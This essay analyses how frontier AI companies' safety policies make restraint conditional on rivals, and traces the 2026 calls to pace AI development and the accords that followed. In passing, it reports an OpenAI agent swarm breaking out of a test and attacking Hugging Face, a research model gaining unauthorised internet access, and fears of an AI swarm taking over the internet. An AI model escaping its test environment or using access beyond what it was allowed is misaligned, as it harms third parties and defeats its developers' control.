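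OpenAI has a clause for exactly that situation, but it allows OpenAI to do less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. It requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in an area such as biological weapons, and during development as well if the capability is "Critical". If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it

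- judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in September the company was still using the existing framework to classify a new model and was still working on one to codify its newer practices.

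Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, gives the company more discretion. When deciding whether to release a model that people might misuse, Google may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. Google reasons that if an equally capable model with few safeguards is already available, its own release probably adds little risk. It may also judge its protection against theft adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI has to remain more protective than the rival. These provisions don't require Google to announce that a rival's weakness influenced a decision. But Google doesn't list rivals' safeguards among the factors that can justify a release when the danger is that the model itself might undermine human control.

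Google also says that some precautions help society much less unless every relevant organisation adopts them. This argument is strongest for security. A thief who wants a powerful model can steal the one with the weakest protection, so if five companies have equally capable models and one has weak security, strong security at the other four protects almost nobody. Google says that for models able to do all the work of its AI researchers, the field as a whole must take on the very high security it recommends. But the argument is much weaker for a company in the lead than for those behind it, because the first company to build such a model has the only copy worth stealing, and its own security would protect everyone until others catch up.

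### Joining clauses and escape clauses

I'll call a condition a *joining clause* if it adds restraint when rivals show restraint, as in Anthropic's June forecast, and an *escape clause* if it removes restraint when rivals don't, as in OpenAI's framework.

Joining clauses and escape clauses differ in what they require of a company that isn't sure what its rivals are doing. Under a joining clause it may carry on as before, but under an escape clause it has to keep its safeguards until it has evidence against its rivals. A promise such as "I'll keep my safeguards if you keep yours" could be read either way. Lawford-Smith replaced "if" with "unless" so that the furniture removers couldn't get out of lifting by staying uncertain. Taken literally, OpenAI's escape clause requires more of an unsure company than Anthropic's joining clauses do.

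The February revision changed what Anthropic must do in cases of doubt. The old policy required it to stop if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the first commitment requires a delay only if Anthropic has clear evidence about its competitors, and the second only if it has strong evidence about them.

Escape clauses have a different weakness when two companies both have them. Suppose companies A and B each block 95 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each may weaken its safeguards if the other's are worse, as long as it stays one point better. If they can measure each other's safeguards accurately, the clauses do little harm. Neither company has an excuse to weaken its safeguards, and even if B fell to 80 for its own reasons, A could fall only to 81, and B would have no excuse to go lower.

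But each company knows all of its own safeguards and sees only some of its rival's. Suppose each therefore rates the other 10 points too low. A thinks B blocks 85 requests, so it allows itself to drop to 86. B then thinks A blocks 76 and drops to 77, and so on:

| | A blocks | B blocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 95 | 95 |
| **A adjusts** | 86 | 95 |
| **B adjusts** | 86 | 77 |
| **A adjusts** | 68 | 77 |
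| **B adjusts** | 68 | 59 |

After two adjustments each, A lets through 32 dangerous requests in 100 and B lets through 41, up from 5 at the start. At every step, each company believed it was still the safer of the two. Each could also believe it was adding no risk, since anyone with a dangerous request could apparently already take it to the other company. Honest underestimates lower contributions in a public goods game in the same way.

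OpenAI's conditions would probably slow this down. Rigorous confirmation should catch some of the errors, and if A had to share information about both sets of safeguards, B could correct it. But by publicly announcing that it has weakened its safeguards, A also gives B part of the confirmation B needs to weaken its own. Google's provisions have fewer conditions that would slow this down.

Two joining clauses can't produce a slide like this. If A and B each promise to adopt any better safeguard the other has, the same 10-point error means that neither notices the other's improvements. Each may wait forever for the other to improve, but neither weakens its safeguards.

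### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a more unusual promise because it worried about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

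This commitment resembles a joining clause, since another project's care about safety triggers OpenAI's restraint. But the other project doesn't have to slow down, so the two can't get stuck waiting for each other to stop. If two careful companies both kept such a promise, the one behind would help the one in front and the race between them would end. However, the company behind would have to accept that the other was careful and ahead, and competitors rarely agree about who is careful or who is ahead.

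It is now unclear whether the promise still holds. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, which compares OpenAI's obligations before and after its corporate restructuring, lists the promise as surviving along with the rest of the Charter. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But according to Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), OpenAI's April 2026 principles omit the promise. OpenAI doesn't seem to have withdrawn it, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

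### The case for these clauses and the case against

Anthropic defends its revision by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one stopped to improve its safeguards while others went ahead with weak ones, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can't reduce the risk as much once a rival has released a dangerous system without protection. If one chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a second chatbot's refusal protects few people and may still frustrate an honest biologist.

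These are serious arguments, and a company that states its conditions openly is at least more honest than one that makes an unconditional promise it expects to break. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is more concerned about Anthropic's earlier promises, many of which he says it abandoned, including one not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake and prefers ambitious goals. In the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.

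The damage to trust matters especially for joining clauses, which work only if rivals believe them. If A thinks B will rewrite its policy once keeping it becomes difficult, B's promise to match A's restraint gives A little reason to go first.

OpenAI's clause also drew criticism when it appeared. Fortune (2025) included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the critics of the new framework. The obvious worry is a race to the bottom, and OpenAI says it will stay more protective than its rivals to avoid one.

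Other critics think that nobody will ever meet the conditions for a joint pause. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that every state and business would have a strong incentive to defect, and that no government could force a powerful one to comply even if it detected the cheating. It argues that a working pause would require worldwide surveillance and control of computing. Fortune thought an agreement unlikely because three of the main labs were heading for stock market listings. It also noted that Anthropic, recently valued at $965 billion, had confidentially filed for its own listing the week before it published the essay. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also notes this timing.

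The timing of Anthropic's offer to pause is weak evidence of its motives. If rivals were never going to accept, the offer would commit a company to almost nothing, so a sincere company and an insincere one might both make it before a stock market listing. A company's efforts to make acceptance more likely are better evidence.

### Are the companies ready?

If the frontier developers have a collective obligation to slow down, each must be ready to do so, just as Caligula's guards had to be ready to act. We can ask whether a company's doubts about the others are reasonable, whether it is prepared to slow down if those doubts are resolved, and whether it is trying to resolve them.

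Anthropic's doubts in the June essay are reasonable, since training runs are easy to hide and nobody has a reliable way to verify a pause. It is less clear how prepared the company is to pause, because it says only that it "expects" to slow down and hasn't worked out what would start or end a pause. A company that was ready could draft those rules now, without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic does better on verification, which it has promised to help make possible.

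Anthropic's policy also makes a firmer commitment, which is that the company *will* delay if it has strong enough evidence about all of its competitors. Requiring evidence about every competitor is reasonable for protection against theft, where one company's weak security can undo the protection provided by the others. It is harder to justify for safeguards that reduce danger gradually. A company that tests its own model more thoroughly makes that model safer even if one competitor tests nothing. Anthropic does aim to give competitors "legible" evidence of its own safety work, which could reduce their doubts about Anthropic.

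An escape clause can't show that a company is ready for joint restraint, because it covers only what the company may stop doing. OpenAI's clause handles doubt well, since the company has to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival's are worse, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to do more if others do. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company has called for international standards, partly to solve collective action problems. Google says the whole field should adopt its security recommendations, which is a start, but its framework doesn't commit it to go further once others have adopted them.

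The Charter is strongest on preparedness, because OpenAI committed itself to a specific action that would require sacrifice and said roughly when it would take it. But if OpenAI meant to act on this commitment, it would presumably have repeated it in its new principles.

### Judging one's own condition

All of these clauses allow a seventh kind of free-riding, in which a company writes its own condition and alone judges whether others have met it. Suppose four of five companies adopt expensive safeguards. The fifth has promised to do the same once it has strong evidence that the others have. It looks at what they have published, decides that the evidence isn't strong, and saves the money. It still benefits if the others' safeguards prevent a disaster, and nobody can show that it has broken its promise.

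A company that judges whether its own condition has been met can avoid acting even if the condition is easy to meet, whereas a researcher who won't stop work until 900 colleagues sign has to rely on that number being hard to reach. Terms such as "comparable safeguards", "strong evidence" and "at or near the frontier" leave the company plenty of room for interpretation. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its three situations applies, and will have to use its best judgement. In OpenAI's framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google still relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

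The companies can also change the conditions. Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy in less than three years. The July version revised what counts as a model that automates AI research. The threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would be without them, but the overall pace stays constant because other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic made this change because it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway acceleration, which it has found hard to define. But the threshold also helps to determine when its commitments about competitors apply, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is a sensible correction or just suits the company.

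Outside checks could help. Anthropic has to publish every change, and roughly once a year it must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether the company reached the right conclusions. Anthropic thinks that, ideally, third parties would decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate. That would also help an honest company that can't tell how careful its competitors are, because those competitors might show an auditor things they wouldn't show a rival.

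## The 2026 calls to slow frontier AI, and what followed

A company that doubts its rivals would slow down is excused from slowing down itself only while it has good reason for that doubt. In September 2026, the heads of several leading American AI companies said publicly, within about a day of one another, that AI development should slow down. If companies can settle such doubts by publicly saying they are willing to slow down, these statements should have begun to settle them.

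### The employees' statement

Employees had made the first declaration, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Their main worry was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. They were asking only for the means to slow down, not yet for a slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

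The signers didn't have to agree on much, as their comments show. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he would rather have a plan than panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help create common knowledge that the companies might need to coordinate. He also wanted them to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

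Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Caligula's guards had no safe way to create common knowledge, but AI researchers can create it by putting their names on a website. However, a list that includes both Gao and Sawyer shows only that the signers want to be able to slow down, not that they would.

Some of the signers, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, already had a good deal of power over the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reported that critics immediately accused the industry of asking Washington to stop work that the companies could in theory stop themselves. The signers could answer that each of them could slow at most one company, and that they were asking for a way to slow all of them.

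### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. His plan had three steps:

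1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic editing them, except to remove sensitive information. Anthropic could not remove a finding just because it was embarrassing. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls this a serious measure but points out that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down. Under Amodei's plan, any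 actual slowdown always depends on someone other than Anthropic.

On the assurance view, if outsiders can confirm what Anthropic is doing, its rivals have less reason to fear that it will cheat on an agreement. Anthropic gets no such information about them unless they let evaluators in too, so going first is a real contribution.

For the third step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to only somewhat fast, and that doing so might make everyone much safer.

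### What his rivals agreed to

Three rivals backed the essay on the day it appeared, but they agreed to very different things.

Sam Altman of OpenAI gave the most specific response. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, quotes him agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and promising that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. He matched Anthropic's one unilateral step and accepted the principle behind the other steps, but didn't say how much OpenAI would slow down or when. He later said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety.

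Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no policy. He also didn't offer to let evaluators into xAI.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said of the essay that "the direction is correct", though the details needed working through. According to ANI's *Direction is correct*, he linked the essay to Google DeepMind's recent proposal for an industry-wide standards body. That was an offer to help organise, but he did not commit Google to anything in the meantime.

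### Replies from Washington and Beijing

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, replied the next day in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces at length. He told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier and, by their own account, a growing lead, so he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Slowing down would earn them goodwill for a later conversation about regulation, he said, but if they didn't, everyone would know that they had only wanted regulation that suited them.

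He also argued that slowing down was in their own interest. A company whose model enabled a devastating cyberattack would face enormous product-liability claims, and customers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. This is a strong but incomplete reply to a company that says being careful would hurt its business. Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm by its own models, but not to worry about a rival that takes risks to keep up. Also, no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

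President Trump rejected the calls outright. Speaking in Ireland on 13 September, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026) reports. The next day he called the danger a hoax. But the government had the power to act. In June it had used export-control law to ban two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

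China's government wasn't interested either. A foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Amodei had given them some grounds for suspicion, because he wanted China's cooperation but also wanted the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

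### How far Amodei would slow down

Amodei thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous, so he wants American companies to slow down only as far as they can without losing their own lead. This is why he supports the chip restrictions, which Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* describes as a way for the companies to slow down while keeping their lead.

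How much room this leaves depends on the size of the lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. With a six-month lead and Chinese companies continuing at full speed, the lead would last six months if the Americans stopped altogether, a year if they dropped to half speed, and two and a half years if they dropped to four-fifths. A modest slowdown can therefore go on for a long time before it reaches Amodei's limit.

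But the Chinese companies might not continue at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. The article puts them 6 to 7 months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow so closely. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies will have less to copy. On this estimate, limiting American companies' computing power or their use of AI to automate research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back new models for longer might not reduce the lead at all.

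### The sceptics' case

The most common accusation was *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airlines in 40 years. The argument about AI is that audits have a fixed cost, so a $10 million audit would barely affect a company with revenue of $10 billion but might put a start-up out of business. Amodei's first essay asked for audits and didn't mention liability, which grows with the harm a product can do and would cost Anthropic more.

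According to Townhall, Meta has the most to lose, because its open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones and would catch up unless regulation held them back. A barrier to competitors would also raise the value of the shares Anthropic was about to sell. If all this is right, the companies calling for a slowdown would be giving up a little speed for much more valuable protection from competition, so they aren't making a sacrifice that others could free-ride on.

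Sacks also argued that METR, the non-profit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, was not independent because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Even if METR is scrupulous, its reports can't reassure a rival that doesn't trust it.

Trump's objection is hard to reconcile with the accusation of regulatory capture. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them, whereas Sacks thought AI leaders were calling for it because they would profit. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that the economist George Stigler had answered Trump's question about 50 years earlier, when he argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

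The capture argument is a good reason to look closely at any particular rule, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true warning. Amodei later answered one part of the argument. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing any weakening of companies' existing liability and saying that states should mostly be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. A company that only wanted protection from lawsuits and state regulators would be unlikely to ask for that.

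Other sceptics doubt that anyone could enforce a limit on the speed of AI development. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier. Amodei had compared his proposal to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. Satellites can count missiles, but, as The New Indian Express puts it, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

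The last objection is that those who don't join will gain. Sacks told CBS News that if American companies paused all development, China would "race ahead", according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. The day before, he had told Amodei and Altman to go ahead and slow down. The remarks are consistent if he meant a limited slowdown, but then his warning about China isn't a reason for Anthropic and OpenAI to refuse one.

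Some critics thought Amodei was asking for too little. Senator Bernie Sanders said that a driver heading for a cliff should brake, not just ease off the accelerator. Mowshowitz objected to Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example that others copy. Amodei admitted that the strategy works best when Anthropic is in the lead, and Mowshowitz replied that staying in the lead also encourages everyone else to go faster.

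### What they had done by December

OpenAI had already paused some of its work before the essay appeared. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI was taking a two-week pause from some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its frontier training now has no live internet connection. Both pauses were brief, and the second was a response to a fault in OpenAI's own systems. But neither depended on what rivals did, although Gao, an OpenAI employee, had written in July that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

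On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the name that Trump had just ordered the government to adopt for AI. The signers came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Each company promised to

- monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour
- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
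- bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- put a committee of its board in charge of the process.

The signers said they would do this "regardless of whether this is required", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports, and agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. None of the four promises concerns speed. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* points out that nobody can enforce it in court.

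Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

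*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed five principles for legislation and described what Anthropic was doing voluntarily. The company had begun working with embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that METR had agreed to assess the company in October, and by the end of November had published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready by then. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it got better at spotting misuse.

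Anthropic also adopted a small speed limit. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company produces a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait leaves 76 days to use each model in building the next one. A 60-day wait leaves 30 days, and a 90-day wait leaves none.

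The table sorts these steps by whether they depended on anyone else. "Only declared" marks statements or promises that had not, by themselves, slowed or changed anything.

| Step | Kind | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Employees' statement** | Only declared | None |
| **Support for pacing from Altman, Musk and Hassabis** | Only declared | None |
| **Evaluators at Anthropic** | Unilateral | None directly |
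| **Evaluators at OpenAI** | Unilateral promise | None directly |
| **OpenAI's August pause** | Unilateral | Two weeks, for some training |
| **OpenAI's September pause** | Unilateral | 11 days, for its most capable models |
| **White House Accord** | Only declared, but without conditions | None |
| **Paris Call** | Only declared | None |
| **Anthropic's pretraining delay** | Unilateral | At least six weeks |
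| **Anthropic's pause in releases** | Unilateral | Delays use more than development |
| **Anthropic's 14-day wait** | Unilateral | Small |
| **Waiting period of 60 to 90 days** | Conditional on Congress | None yet |
| **Limits agreed between companies** | Conditional on rivals and government help | None yet |
| **Speed limit agreed with China** | Conditional on both governments | None yet |

### Whether the declarations gave assurance

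The declarations alone were weak evidence that anyone would slow down. In both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each developer is better off if its rival slows down, even if it has decided to race. Each therefore has a reason to say it favours slowing down, whatever it intends to do, and its rival knows this.

The companies' actions are better evidence, because they had to give something up. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is about half its lead. But the delay also had some benefits Anthropic wanted anyway, since it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Investors didn't seem to mind either. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 10 per cent on the day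 of the announcement, though share prices move for many reasons.

A company might prefer to keep a finding like METR's from its competitors. Such evidence can alarm them as well as reassure them. A rival that learns that AI is nearly doubling Anthropic's rate of progress has more reason both to want an agreement and to hurry.

It is hard to tell whether any rival slowed down in response. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but models take months to build, so the releases are weak evidence of what Google has done since September.

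### Whether they began to organise

The months after July went better by Collins's standard, which requires each party to take steps towards acting together. Amodei hired evaluators and drafted an outline for legislation, and Hassabis promoted a standards body. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published figures showing how its pretraining had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using the figures to set the pace. The figures are for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so they are at least a partial answer to Lambert's complaint that nobody can measure the frontier.

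Even the US and Chinese governments took some limited action. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

But when they endorsed the essay, Altman, Musk and Hassabis didn't say how much they would slow down if the others did, or what evidence they would need first. Without those terms, each company could spend years organising a slowdown without learning whether its rivals' conditions had been met. Schulman had asked the companies to start designing mechanisms for this themselves, and any of them could have published its terms right away.

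### Who still had an excuse

No company could cite its rivals' inaction as a reason not to let evaluators in, improve its security or test its models more carefully. These measures do some good even if no other company adopts them, and the Accord's signers had promised several of them unconditionally. Altman had also given up the excuse that OpenAI had to wait for Congress or antitrust regulators before acting.

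Slowing down is harder to judge. If Sacks was right that Anthropic and OpenAI were a duopoly, only those two needed to slow down to slow the frontier, and after 12 September each had heard the other say that it wanted to. Each could still reasonably doubt how far the other would go, and both could point to the companies behind them. But Townhall and ChinaTalk estimated that Meta was about four months behind and the Chinese companies six or seven. Those gaps are a reason not to stop for a year, but a poor reason not to slow down for a few weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI in effect accepted this when they each delayed or paused work unilaterally. Google's claim that its latest Gemini model leads an independent ranking of coding agents weakens the duopoly argument.

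On the readiness view, a willing member must also help to signal and organise, so Musk and Hassabis could more easily excuse doing little than doing nothing. Hassabis had a proposal for signalling and organising, while Musk had offered three words and later signed the Accord.

If the American and Chinese governments share a duty to slow the race, neither seems to have been ready to fulfil it. Trump said that he wanted to win, not that he would slow down if he could trust China, and someone who wants to win would presumably keep going if his opponent stopped. The Chinese government had reasonable doubts about a plan that included chip restrictions, but it rejected a slowdown without saying what would change its mind. According to Aas, doubt excuses only those who would act if it were removed. On the assurance view, neither government is to blame, but there is little hope of changing their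 behaviour with better inspections.

### Agreeing and waiting

An eighth kind of free-riding is to agree in public that everyone should act, then wait for another party or a government to begin. By mid-September, each of the main parties had someone else to wait for. The companies said binding limits needed government help. Sacks said the companies should slow down first and talk about regulation afterwards. Trump said the United States couldn't give up its lead over China, and China said the United States was trying to hold it back.

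Endorsing a call to slow down requires almost nothing of people and earns them a reputation for caution. If others slow down, they share the benefit, and if nobody does, they can say they were in favour all along. Unlike a company that writes its own condition into a safety policy, they don't have to name a condition that somebody might one day meet. Each new endorsement also makes a general agreement seem more likely, so waiting for one looks sensible.

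Some of those who called for a slowdown also acted. Anthropic delayed its next model, and OpenAI stopped training for a time. But Anthropic waits only 14 days, though Amodei thinks 60 to 90 would be right, and he is leaving the longer wait to Congress. He has a reason, since a long wait by one company might only give another the lead. Altman could give the same reason for keeping OpenAI's pauses short. Either man could test this reason by naming a longer wait that his company would adopt on the day the other company did.
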